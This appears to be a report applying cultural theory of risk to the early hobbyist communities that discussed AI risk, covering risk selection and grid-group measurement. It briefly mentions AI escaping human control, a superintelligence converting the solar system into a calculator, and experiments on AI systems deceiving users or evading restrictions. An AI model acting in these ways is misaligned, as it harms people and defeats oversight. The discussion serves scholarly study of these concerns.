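# Cultural Theory and the First Communities to Worry About AI Risk

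## The question, and the groups that first took AI risk seriously

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe or human extinction. From the late 1990s until well into the 2000s, the people who regularly discussed it were mostly hobbyists on mailing lists and blogs. University AI departments had the expertise, and government safety agencies had long experience anticipating accidents, but neither made AI risk a regular topic. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on what research with human subjects can add to the study of AI, dates AI safety as a formal field only to the mid-2010s. It traces the field's intellectual roots to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both had been active in the hobbyist circles since the 1990s.

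In what follows, "AI risk" means only catastrophic danger. This definition deliberately excludes other harms from AI, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and lost jobs, which other people study. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the label "AI-Ethics community" for researchers who concentrate on immediate harms and "AI-Safety community" for those who fear, for instance, that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) will bring about a general catastrophe. The two often form opposing camps, though some of their concerns overlap.

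Why did worry about AI risk first take hold among hobbyists? One possible answer comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that a group's organization influences which dangers its members single out, and that small egalitarian groups tend to focus on vast, hidden ones. They had environmentalists in mind, and whether their argument also fits the people who first worried about AI depends a good deal on who those people were.

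### The early carriers

In this report, the early carriers are the small communities that kept up an organized discussion of AI risk before universities, companies and governments did. Individual writers had raised the possibility of uncontrollable machines much earlier.

The oldest group was the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They were transhumanists, people who favor using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by Bostrom, who took part in the movement. The Extropians' email list introduced many people to these ideas.

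AI was one of several interests on that list, along with nanotechnology, life extension and freezing the dead for later revival. In September 1998 its members spent two weeks discussing the "singularity", the idea that smarter-than-human intelligence would change the world in ways people can't foresee. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson et al., 1998) contains fifteen of the messages. Hal Finney discussed whether humans could understand their posthuman successors at all. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose account of the singularity was under debate, replied himself, as did the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

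Yudkowsky soon started his own list, for "Singularitarians", in March 1999. Announcing it, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, called the Extropians list, as much as anything, its "original parent", and passed on a complaint that people there talked too little about what to do now. His longer-lasting list was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a label for the most extreme ideas about the future. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first email went out on 6 February 2000, and its subjects included superintelligent AI and existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. SL4 kept its tie to the Extropians, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its chat server. He also told newcomers that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

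On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the organization later known for its warnings about AI began with a plan to build it. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. By 2010 the mission statement included improving the odds that humanity survives future technology. On 30 January 2013 the organization became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

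Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky became its main writers. The blog was nominally about errors in reasoning, but in late 2008 they used it for a long debate about how abruptly a self-improving AI might overtake everyone else. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog that started with his Overcoming Bias posts. The people who gathered around the two blogs are called the rationalists. In its own account of 2009, the Singularity Institute (SIAI) called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

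Hobbyists and institutions were not entirely separate. Oxford University had housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in its philosophy faculty since 2005, and *everything-list and the Singularity*, by the founder of another mailing list, described LessWrong as sponsored by that institute and effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky. A university was therefore involved early on, though through a transhumanist philosopher rather than its computer scientists. In December 2009, almost ten years after the first SL4 email, the third edition of Stuart Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* became the first to mention Friendly AI, and it cited Yudkowsky.

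The same people appear repeatedly in these records. Hanson was on the Extropians list in 1998 and running a blog in 2006, and Yudkowsky was in all five groups. Because the groups shared members, a server and a founder, they are closer to one case than to five, so a theory that fits all of them has weaker support than if it fit five independent groups.

By 2026, concern about AI risk had reached the companies that build AI and had led to public protest. *Whose Safety?* (2026) observes that the companies' published safety frameworks show the influence of AI safety's concern with catastrophic harm. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that activists held a "Stop the AI Race" protest.

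### What Douglas and Wildavsky set out to explain

Mary Douglas (1921–2007) was a British anthropologist in the tradition of Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who looked for the social roots of religion and thought. She had made her name with *Purity and Danger*, a study of ideas about pollution and taboo. Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993) was an American political scientist at Berkeley who worked on government budgets and public policy. They came together at the Russell Sage Foundation in New York. Wildavsky became its president in 1977 and Douglas came to lead work on culture, according to Dustin Stoltz's *Diagram of Theory* (2014). Wildavsky arrived puzzled that much of the American public had rather suddenly turned against nuclear power after celebrating it.

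Douglas and Wildavsky started from the premise that nobody can know all the dangers there are, so every person and every society has to guard against some and neglect the rest. They wanted to know how that choice is made, and why the United States in particular, and in the 1970s, came to worry about pollution, nuclear plants and technological threats to the planet. They thought existing psychological theories of fear focused too much on the individual mind, and they did not accept that the facts had simply become clearer.

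The model came from anthropology, Douglas's field. Anthropologists had long recorded beliefs that tie misfortune to misconduct, such as the belief that a child died because its mother committed adultery. This belief is about danger, but it also discourages adultery. Douglas and Wildavsky proposed to look at modern fears in the same way, and used the Amish and the Hutterites to connect village studies to the United States. In June 1982, a Kirkus Reviews critic singled out the contrast central to the book's American chapters, between what Douglas and Wildavsky call the center and the border. The center consists of established hierarchies and markets, and the border consists of voluntary, egalitarian groups that share a doctrine and criticize the center.

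The environmental movement included both kinds of organization. The Sierra Club, an old conservation society, tended toward hierarchy, while Friends of the Earth and the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against a nuclear plant, were sectarian. Two organizations can defend the same forests but differ in how their members deal with one another, and the theory uses that difference to explain which dangers each one worries about.

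Douglas and Wildavsky also had to explain why the border had grown after the Second World War. They pointed to a larger class of affluent college graduates, the rise of service jobs, the civil rights movement and distrust after Vietnam and Watergate. On their account, these ordinary historical causes produced more groups organized in a certain way, and those groups then produced the alarm about risk.

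### The explanation in six premises

Douglas uses "sect" to mean a voluntary group with a strong boundary and little internal rank. It is one of the four forms of organization she distinguished, and the term is not an insult.

1. Evidence does not settle which dangers a group attends to. There are too many dangers to watch and too little is known about most of them, so something else has to do part of the selecting.
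2. A group's organization shapes its choice. People in a ranked bureaucracy and people in a commune can face the same facts and worry about different things.
3. Sects choose dangers that are vast, hidden and irreversible.
4. The early carriers were sects.
5. That is why they chose AI risk.
6. This origin marked how the danger was described and how outsiders received it.

The general theory of 1982 covers only the claims about evidence, organization and sects. The chapter titles follow the same order, from "Risks are Selected" to "The Center is Complacent" and "The Border is Alarmed". The claims about AI apply that theory to a new case, and each of them could be false even if Douglas and Wildavsky were right about everything they studied.

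Bostrom's history has evidence both for and against the claim that the first groups to worry about AI risk were sects. Extropianism at first had "a clear libertarian flavor", and one of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", free-market thinkers' term for order that nobody plans. In Douglas and Wildavsky's scheme, such people look more like the market, which belongs to the center and should be relaxed about technology. Yet Bostrom also says that he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 partly to get away from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. A critic's sneer is poor evidence of how a group works, but it does at least show that some outsiders had noticed a boundary.

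The step to premise 5 has a gap. If the early carriers were sects, and sects favor vast, hidden, irreversible dangers, then we should expect them to worry about something of that kind, but the theory gives no reason for that danger to be AI. Molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials atom by atom, was at least as prominent in the same circles. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for it and see it safely introduced, and Bostrom mentions vast new arsenals as its dark side in his history. Explaining the concern with AI in particular requires something more, perhaps the interests of one founder or the fact that the members knew about computers.

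Premise 5 requires that the organization came before the concern and produced it. But people who already feared AI may have sought one another out, and a group that believes it alone sees the end coming might well become insular afterwards. The founders of the Singularity Institute had an organization, with a mailing list around it, before the danger of AI became their stated purpose, but the dates alone don't settle whether the organization produced the concern.

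Premise 6 is less open to objection than it looks, because it does not depend on premise 5. Even if the members' concern came from their reading or technical training, and not from how their groups were organized, the public still first heard of AI risk from transhumanists and bloggers, along with their vocabulary and reputation.

A short search of the web and of preprints in 2026 turned up no published study that applies Douglas and Wildavsky's theory to the early carriers. A search that short can't show that none exists. Several works come near:

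- Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the later community through its web forums, career advising and forecasting, among other things. They call it an "epistemic community", one that building the community and producing knowledge jointly sustain. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes their findings, they describe close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of monoculture. A cultural theorist would find all of that familiar, but group and grid, Douglas's two measures of organization, are not their tools.
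- Gebru and Torres (2024), whose argument *Whose Safety?* takes up, trace AI safety back through the rationalists, the Extropians and the transhumanists to the eugenics tradition. Theirs is a genealogy of ideas. It concerns what people inherited, where Douglas would look at how they lived together.
- *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) does use the cultural theory of risk, on American adults and their attitudes to AI and to driving safety. The early groups don't come into it.
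- You On AI Encyclopedia's *Risk and Culture*, an unsigned web entry, comes closest in spirit, since it holds that the AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationist communities each select dangers by cultural logic. It offers no evidence about any of them and has nothing on the mailing lists.

The application is therefore a new argument, resting on the groups' own records, and no authority in cultural theory stands behind it.

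Cultural theory also can't settle whether AI risk is real. The *New York Times Book Review* took Douglas and Wildavsky to mean that nobody should accept complaints about hazards at face value, and that one should look for the form of social organization that a complaint defends or attacks. That is reasonable advice for studying the people who complain, but it doesn't help assess the hazard. A protest group may have focused on a reactor because the fear held the group together, and the reactor may still have a cracked pipe. The explanation also applies to the people who kept quiet. "The Center is Complacent" offers a social cause for the AI departments' lack of interest as readily as "The Border is Alarmed" does for the hobbyists' alarm, and neither cause shows that anyone was mistaken.

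Such an explanation can change how much weight an outsider gives to the mere fact that a group is worried. If the rationalists would have found some vast hidden danger whatever the evidence, their alarm is a weak reason to think AI is dangerous, and anyone relying on it should rely on it less. Their arguments about machines are a separate matter and have to be checked one by one.

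## Why groups have to choose which dangers to worry about

Douglas and Wildavsky sorted the public worries of their time into four kinds: foreign affairs, crime, pollution and economic collapse. Money a country spends on one is not available for the others. Risk selection is how a group chooses some dangers to attend to and leaves others aside. The dangers it attends to at a given time are its risk portfolio. Cultural theory's first premise is that evidence does not settle which dangers go into the portfolio.

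Calculating the size of risks doesn't remove the need to choose among them. The usual technical method multiplies the size of a loss by its probability and ranks the largest product first. Suppose one danger kills a hundred people every year, and another has a one in ten thousand chance each year of killing a million. Both come to a hundred expected deaths a year, but few people would be indifferent between them, and they would disagree about which is worse. In *Cultural theory and risk*, a review of the theory, Tansey and O'Riordan (1999) add that the method already contains a choice its users rarely state, which is to reduce the largest risks.

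People also disagree about what to count as a loss. In a handbook chapter also called *Risk and Culture*, John Adams (2016) describes what happens when residents complain about a fast, busy road. The highway engineers check their accident map, find few or no accidents, and conclude that the road is safe. But accidents are rare partly because parents forbid their children to cross the road and old people are afraid to. The residents and the engineers can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether there is a problem.

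Douglas and Wildavsky put the two sources of difficulty into a table. Knowledge about a danger may be certain or uncertain, and people may or may not agree on what they want.

| | Knowledge is certain | Knowledge is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent is complete** | Problem: technical. Solution: calculation. | Problem: information. Solution: research. |
| **Consent is contested** | Problem: disagreement. Solution: coercion or discussion. | Problem: knowledge and consent. Solution: unknown. |

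Calculation works only in the top left cell. *Risk and Culture* places the important disputes of its day in the bottom right, and one of its examples is American drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to limit trihalomethanes, which form when waterworks chlorinate water. The waterworks complained that there was no hard evidence of harm. Somebody had to decide without it, because any cancers might take twenty-five years to appear and treating the water cost less than proving that it needed treatment.

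### Danger and blame

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that where evidence doesn't settle which dangers a group worries about, the choice depends largely on blame. Their cases come from places where this connection is easier for an outsider to see.

The Lele of Zaire, among whom Douglas had done fieldwork, lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but they worried especially about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in September 1982, asked whether that list is any stranger than the list of causes Americans campaign about, which generally aren't the greatest risks Americans face either.

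The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, live on milk. A Hima who has eaten vegetables must fast for twelve hours and take a purge before drinking any, because the Hima believe the cows would otherwise suffer. Farmers live among the Hima and compete with them for land, and since farmers eat vegetables, the rule makes it unthinkable for a farmer to keep a cow. Tansey and O'Riordan mention another Hima belief, that cattle sicken and die after contact with women, which helps to keep men's and women's work apart. Cattle do sicken and die, and the belief explains this in a way that supports an arrangement the Hima already have.

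Bad water was a persistent danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when the persecution of Jews began and their persecutors accused them of poisoning the wells. This is the most telling of the cases because the water was already bad before people found someone to blame for it.

In *Risk and Blame*, Douglas (1992) illustrated the general pattern with the example of a woman's death. The mourners may decide that she broke a taboo, that a rival's magic was stronger than hers, or that a hidden enemy of the community killed her. Depending on the explanation, they then purify themselves, demand compensation or hunt for the traitor. Douglas thought that a community tends to settle on one kind of explanation, which fits how it is organized.

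Mary Douglas at first supposed that modern people were different because they knew the real causes of things from science. She gave that up in the 1970s, when people began blaming technology itself. Tansey and O'Riordan give the modern example of HIV, which many people in the 1980s tied to the supposed immorality of homosexuality and promiscuity, although a virus does not infect people according to their morals.

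### Chosen dangers can be real

Douglas repeatedly denied that her argument meant people invent their dangers. She came to think that the phrase "social construction of risk" had caused much of the confusion. In a 1997 passage that Tansey and O'Riordan quote, she suggested "social construal" instead, because "all evidence has to be construed". To construe something is to interpret it, so there must be something to interpret. Tansey and O'Riordan also note that cultural theorists don't dispute the technical procedures for identifying hazards. They object to the assumption that identifying a hazard settles what we must do about it.

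Hacking liked the book, but he thought it sometimes came close to treating everything people perceive as a product of their culture, and that readers would occasionally want to protest that some pollution is real. Vegetables in a Hima's stomach don't generally make the cows ill, while most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. Douglas and Wildavsky drew many distinctions but did not emphasize this one.

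He added that modern dangers change quickly. New technology gets rid of smallpox and brings in hazards that nobody has met before. Wildavsky lived near the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. Douglas had taught in London, not far from a plant handling liquefied natural gas on an island in the Thames, where a British government report of 1978 put the chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year. Hacking asked whether anyone needs sociology to explain why people living near such places are scared. When Americans turned against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, he thought, the new arms race had more to do with it than anything an anthropologist could teach. (He even suggested that alarmed sects might be useful for noticing new dangers.)

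The best reply to Hacking accepts that most of the dangers in a modern portfolio are real. Most of the dangers left out of it are real too, so being real can't explain the selection. Hacking's own review has a good example. London's last legendary smog came in 1962, and the ban on smoky fuel that ended such fogs did not come from a mass movement. Popular agitation about the environment began in America around 1965, when pollution was often less bad than it had been. Douglas made a similar point by comparing countries. She accepted that technological risks had risen throughout the industrial world, but a rise common to America and France doesn't explain why Americans had become more politically aware of those risks than the French had.

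Douglas gives the comparison in a sentence, without figures. Even if it holds, it shows only that something besides the hazard played a part, and America and France differ in far more than how their protest groups are organized. The arms race still supports Hacking, because fear of the bomb rose when the danger seemed to rise. Events therefore sometimes have a large influence on which dangers people worry about. The premise still holds if it means that the less the evidence settles, the more other influences can affect the choice.

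### The dangers on offer around 2000

At the turn of the century, the evidence settled very little about AI risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) is a good record of what else a worried person could have chosen. It defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. It then lists, roughly in order of probability, the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, which Bostrom called "bangs".

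| Rank | Danger | What Bostrom had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | An argument that tiny self-copying robots would be easier to build than a defense against them |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Existing arsenals, with poorly understood effects on climate |
| 3 | Humanity lives in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down | A philosophical argument |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A thought experiment |
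| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | A mousepox virus that researchers had accidentally made lethal to every infected mouse |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | An argument that careful engineering could prevent it |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nothing, by definition |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Speculation, against the fact that cosmic rays already collide at higher energies |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Past epidemics, and the growth of travel and cities |
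| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | An estimate that a body at least a kilometer across hits Earth about every half-million years |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | A guess about what happened on Venus |

The thought experiment in fourth place is about a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. Nobody had built anything like that machine or the robots in first place. Asteroids, which have the best statistics on the list, come tenth, and this makes sense because the statistics show that such impacts are rare. Observations could move a danger down the list, but there was almost no basis for ranking the dangers that no one had observed.

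Bostrom offered his ranking as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim. He wrote that a better ranking would require knowing such things as how much harder it is to design a worldwide defense against nanotechnology than to design the robot it must stop, or how likely superintelligence is to arrive first, and that people could only guess at these. He also pointed out that people can't learn about existential risks by trial and error, because no one would be left to learn from the error. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, but called this his subjective opinion. All of these judgments belong on the right-hand side of Douglas and Wildavsky's table, where knowledge is uncertain.

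The definition excluded some dangers before anyone estimated their probability. Bostrom left loss of biodiversity and the buildup of air pollution off the list because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity. Both were central concerns of the environmental movement that Douglas and Wildavsky had studied. A Greenpeace advertisement that Hacking quoted in 1982 warned that people then living might see a million species disappear. Bostrom could agree that this was likely and still not count it, since he put threats to biodiversity among the disasters that humanity can survive. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the threshold needlessly high, so that planet-wide calamities causing mass suffering but not extinction fall into a lesser category. Whether they belong there is a question about values, which better probability estimates would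 not answer.

In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom introduced the list as an expanded version of a talk he had given at one of the institute's gatherings. Nanotechnology, the institute's own subject, was first and sixth on the list. A cultural theorist would notice that, but it may only mean that the people who had thought hardest about nanotechnology had the best arguments about it. Bostrom asked whether bias might distort such judgments, and he discussed films, novels and the overconfidence of motorists. These are all influences on individuals, and he didn't consider the influence of the company a person keeps. Douglas had complained of the same omission among professional students of risk, who in her view started with the individual and never looked further.

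Ranking a danger did not settle what to do about it. In the same paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. The first communities to worry about AI risk could therefore agree that AI might destroy the world and still want it developed sooner.

### What more evidence changes

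By 2026, people no longer have to argue about AI risk from thought experiments alone. Researchers can run experiments on working systems to see whether they deceive users or get around restrictions. They can measure how the length and difficulty of the tasks these systems can finish change from year to year, and study incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization. Researchers can now test the earlier steps of the argument, about whether machines ever pursue goals their makers didn't intend, but the last steps remain as speculative as before because nobody has observed a superintelligence or human extinction.

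As the evidence for a danger grows, a group's organization explains less about whether its members worry about it. Adams recalls that ignorance and industry resistance hid the dangers of asbestos and smoking until medical statisticians revealed them. Before then, it might have been informative to ask what sort of person worried about asbestos, but nearly everyone now accepts the danger, so we can learn almost nothing about a person's groups from their worry about it. Where science can't settle an argument, Adams thinks people feel free to act on their beliefs, prejudices or superstitions. He puts global warming in that class, which most climate scientists would dispute, so people can disagree even about what science has settled.

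Douglas would probably have disputed the idea that evidence leaves less for her theory to explain. "Knowledge always lacks," she wrote, and anyone who wants to cast blame will find a loophole in the evidence. Adams gives an example that supports her. On the twenty-fifth anniversary of Britain's seat-belt law, the transport department and two safety bodies claimed that it had saved 60,000 lives. That is 2,400 a year, more than the number of car occupants who had been dying annually before the law, yet he says many people believed it. But far less was known about superintelligence in 2000 than about seat belts in 2008, and a theory about what fills gaps in knowledge has more to explain where the gaps are wider.

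Evidence can move a danger from the right-hand column of the table to the left, but it can't by itself move one from the bottom row to the top. An experiment in which an AI system deceives its testers might convince a researcher who studies biased hiring software that AI risk is real, but she could still think the money should go to the people the software is rejecting now.

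## Grid and group: describing how a group is organized

The second premise of the explanation is that a group's organization shapes which dangers it chooses to worry about. To test this, an observer has to describe the organization without mentioning the dangers. If the observer calls a group a sect because its members expect a catastrophe, then sects expect catastrophes by definition. Mary Douglas recognized this problem in a 1978 passage, quoted by Melton (2003) in *Measuring Culture and Cultural Change*, where she set out to find beliefs that were "not circularly implied in the definition of social context".

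### The two axes

Douglas's way of describing organization began with families. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, she recalls that the sociologist Basil Bernstein objected to *Purity and Danger* because she had written as if everyone minded dirt, and some people don't. A painter absorbed in his work, for example, cares about disorder on the palette and the canvas but may urinate in the studio sink with the coffee mugs still in it.

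Bernstein was studying how parents control their children. In some homes the youngest goes to bed first and the eldest last, everyone has a fixed place at the table, and nobody discusses these rules. In others the children may challenge any rule, and parents defend it with personal reasons, such as a headache or a tired father. Douglas borrowed his two-dimensional scheme and published her own version in *Natural Symbols* (1970).

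Her horizontal axis, group, measures how far membership of a bounded unit shapes a person's life. Someone who goes to church once a year scores low, and a nun whose convent takes up all her time for life scores very high. The vertical axis, grid, measures how far rank, role and rules prescribe what a person may do. A regiment, with its timetable and rules for behavior, is high on grid. *Revisiting the culture–social structure duality debate through the lens of personal networks* (Molina, McCarty and colleagues, 2025) links group to the question "who am I" and grid to "what can I do".

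A person can score high on one axis and low on the other. Members of a commune may share everything and have no ranks. In Douglas's example, the Queen of England belonged with prisoners on the diagram, because protocol governed nearly everything she did and she had no group of equals to support her.

### The four forms

Dividing each axis into high and low gives four forms of organization. Writers on the theory use many different names for them, so the table lists the names side by side. From here on, this report uses the first name in each cell.

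| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| **High grid** | Isolates. Also: fatalists, stratified individuals, atomized subordination, despotism | Hierarchy. Also: positional, ascribed hierarchy, complex groups |
| **Low grid** | Individualist organization. Also: markets, competitive individualists, libertarianism | Sect. Also: enclave, egalitarian group, factionalism |

Douglas herself is responsible for much of the variety in terms. At different times she called the bottom right corner factionalism, the sect and the enclave. She replaced "hierarchy" with "positional" because radicals criticized the older word so much.

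**Hierarchy.** The family with the fixed bedtimes is a small hierarchy, and a government ministry is a large one. According to *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (Favre and Sornette, 2016), people in a hierarchy tend to see nature as stable within limits that certified experts can determine. They therefore fear that somebody will go beyond the limits, and they blame people who disregard rules and rank. *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk* (Thompson, 1980) gives an extreme case, in which a high-caste Hindu may refuse cooked rice because the shadow of an untouchable has fallen on it. The rice is no more harmful than before, but in Thompson's view the shadow endangers the caste order.

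**Individualist organization.** In a street market, traders pick their own partners and rivals, and anyone with a better offer can take a competitor's customers. People who live this way tend to think that nature recovers from whatever they do to it. Thompson's entrepreneur expects the long run to be like the present. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, explains that such people would dismiss warnings about the environment because accepting them would invite restrictions on commerce. They do see interference as a serious danger, and they blame whoever interferes.

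**Sect.** Some neighbors start a campaign against a new road. They have no chair, and nobody has the authority to give orders, so they treat one another as equals. They think of nature as fragile and tend to worry about vast, hidden dangers. They blame these dangers on powerful outsiders and, if things go badly, on traitors among themselves. Thompson lists accusations, denunciations, confessions and expulsions among the ways a sect guards its boundary.

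**Isolates**, such as prisoners and closely supervised servants, live under rules that other people make and have no group to take their side. They see nature as a lottery, with no pattern that would make planning worthwhile and nobody in particular to blame. Douglas used this category to criticize economists who attributed the apathy of some poor communities to tradition. New landlords had often driven these people off their land, and she thought their present constraints had made them fatalists. She clearly meant that people's social organization comes first and their outlook follows from it.

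Thompson wanted a fifth category for the hermit, who deliberately keeps out of other people's networks. He also distinguished people who have no group around them to join from people whose group has expelled them. Both score low on group, but the difference matters for judging how strongly a group holds its members.

Douglas and Wildavsky's center covers two corners of the diagram, hierarchy and individualist organization, and their border is the sect corner. Isolates hardly figure in the conflict between center and border because, as Douglas puts it, no one asks for their opinion. Individualists play down technological danger to protect commerce, while people in hierarchies play it down because they hear the warning as an accusation that those in charge are incompetent.

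The theory classifies an informal group with little internal rank as a sect if its boundary is strong and as a sort of market if its boundary is weak. It predicts opposite attitudes to technological danger in sects and markets, so its prediction for such a group depends on how strong the boundary is, and a way of measuring that would be useful.

### Putting numbers on a group

Gross and Rayner (1985), in *Measuring culture*, made the best-known attempt to measure grid and group. They imagined a community near a planned nuclear plant, where researchers observe five groups with different views of the plant for three months each. The researchers describe what they see using nine indices, five for group and four for grid. Melton explains that each member receives a score between 0 and 1 on every index, and that averaging over members and then over the indices for each axis gives the group one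 position on that axis. A position above 0.50 counts as high.

The table shows the arithmetic for an invented mailing list about future technology with ten members. One member founded the list and moderates it, and another looks after the server. The simple fractions in the table are based on a plain reading of the indices' names, not on Gross and Rayner's own formulas.

| Index | Plain reading | The invented list | Score |
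|---|---|---|---|
| *Group* | | | |
| Proximity | How directly members are in touch | 30 of the 45 pairs write to each other (1 point each); 15 are linked through a third member (half a point each) | 0.83 |
| Transitivity | How often two people who share a correspondent also write to each other | 90 of 150 cases | 0.60 |
| Frequency | Share of free time spent with the group | Two members spend 16 of their 40 free hours a week; eight spend 6 | 0.20 |
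| Scope | Share of a person's activities that involve other members | Of ten kinds of activity, eight members share one and two share three | 0.14 |
| Impermeability | Share of would-be members who are refused | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| *Grid* | | | |
| Specialization | Share of the group's roles that a member does not fill | Of five roles, eight members fill three and two fill four | 0.36 |
| Asymmetry | Share of pairs in which one person has a power that the other lacks | The founder can block the other nine: 9 of 45 pairs | 0.20 |
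| Entitlement | Share of a member's roles held by right | Only the founder holds one, out of her four roles | 0.03 |
| Accountability | Share of exchanges in which one person calls another to account | 10 of 200 | 0.05 |

The group average is 0.36 and the grid average is 0.16. Both are low, so the list is an individualist organization. Cultural theorists would expect its members to be relaxed about technology.

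If the founder then turns away sixteen of the next twenty applicants, impermeability rises from 0.05 to 0.80, and the group average from 0.36 to 0.51. The list now counts as a sect, though most people wouldn't call it one, since its members still spend a fifth of their free time on it and do almost nothing else together.

The result also depends on which indices the observer uses. For a trial on student societies, Melton kept only frequency, scope and impermeability as measures of group. On those three the choosy list scores 0.38, which again makes it a market. The researcher Douglas Caulkins, whom Melton cites, thought impermeability came closest to what Mary Douglas meant by group, and on that index alone the list scores 0.80. Proximity and transitivity overstate how strong a group a mailing list is, since its members can all easily write to each other.

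Thompson had already given a reason to distrust such averages. He held that grid and group allow only ordinal measurement, so one can rank groups but can't say how far apart they are. Averaging assumes that those distances are meaningful. Tansey and O'Riordan add that the typology is relative, so a group is high or low only in comparison with another. They also report that Gross and Rayner admitted their quantitative method would be extremely difficult to carry out.

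Melton's small trial supports this. He tested whether a short survey could reproduce the scores from a shortened version of Gross and Rayner's method, using answers from 94 members of five student organizations at Illinois Wesleyan University. He had hoped that the two methods would agree to within 0.10, but they did so for one of the five organizations on grid and two on group. He set one organization aside as an outlier, called the remaining gaps close enough, and concluded that the survey was valid, though his figures are less encouraging than that conclusion suggests.

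### Seven questions for groups that left only records

Archives, written rules and members' recollections are enough to place a past group roughly on the grid and group scales. More detailed questions can't be answered this way, because a researcher can't go back and observe a 1998 mailing list for three months, and its archive doesn't record how members spent their time away from the list.

| Question | Axis | Nearest index | Typical answer for a sect |
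|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Group | Impermeability | Only people whom members have vetted |
| How much time does the group take? | Group | Frequency | Most of what members have to spare |
| How far does it reach into work and home? | Group | Scope | Members also live or work together |
| Who holds rank? | Grid | Asymmetry, entitlement | Officially nobody |
| What rules bind members? | Grid | Specialization | Few that give different people different duties |
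| How does the group punish offenders? | Grid | Accountability | By expelling them, or hardly at all |
| What does leaving cost? | Group | None | Friends, perhaps income, and a sense of purpose |

The question about work and home draws on Douglas's description of strong group, which Melton quotes. She looked for common residence, shared work, shared resources and recreation, and control over marriage and kinship. She also noted that a sect can't call on the law to punish offenders because it has withdrawn from the wider society. It can expel them, but its leaders don't want to lose people.

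None of Gross and Rayner's indices covers what members lose by leaving, which belongs on the list because of Thompson's point about expelled members. Two groups might both admit anyone and take ten hours a week, but if people can leave one easily and would lose all their friends by leaving the other, the second binds its members much more strongly.

A rule counts toward grid mainly when it treats people differently. A group that asks everyone to give a tenth of their income to a cause makes a heavy demand, but the demand applies equally to everyone, so the rule counts more toward group than toward grid. Because the scale is relative, the answers are most useful when compared with those for a similar organization from the same years, such as a university department or a professional society.

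### One worldview or several

A person might work for a firm, sit on a school committee and write to a mailing list, each of which may be organized differently. Cultural theorists disagree about whether people keep one outlook in all their groups or change it from one to the next. Steve Rayner, Gross's co-author, named these positions the stability hypothesis and the mobility hypothesis.

Douglas favored stability, the view that people look for consistency, so the different parts of a person's life tend to match at any one time. Someone from a hierarchical family, for example, will tend to choose a hierarchical job and join hierarchical organizations. In her history of the theory, she still expects people to move across the diagram, by choice or because circumstances force them to.

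Rayner thought that people "flit like butterflies from context to context" and change their arguments as they go. An appeal to the common good does poorly in a competitive market, where a speaker would do better to talk about opportunity. Favre and Sornette describe a similar idea, the "multiple selves" hypothesis, that a person may prefer one form of organization in one part of life and another elsewhere. They stress that the four worldviews that go with these forms aren't personality types.

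The disagreement affects what counts as evidence about the early carriers. If Douglas was right, a member's job and politics are evidence of the kind of group he would join, and a convinced free-marketeer should feel uncomfortable in a sect. If Rayner was right, the same man could bargain all day in a software company and guard the boundary of a small circle of believers at night, and only the circle's own organization would matter there. The views can't both be wholly right, but each may hold for some people.

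### What the surveys found

Most tests of the theory ask individuals about their opinions and then about the dangers they fear. Each person answers once, in one setting, and the researchers assume she would give the same answers in any other.

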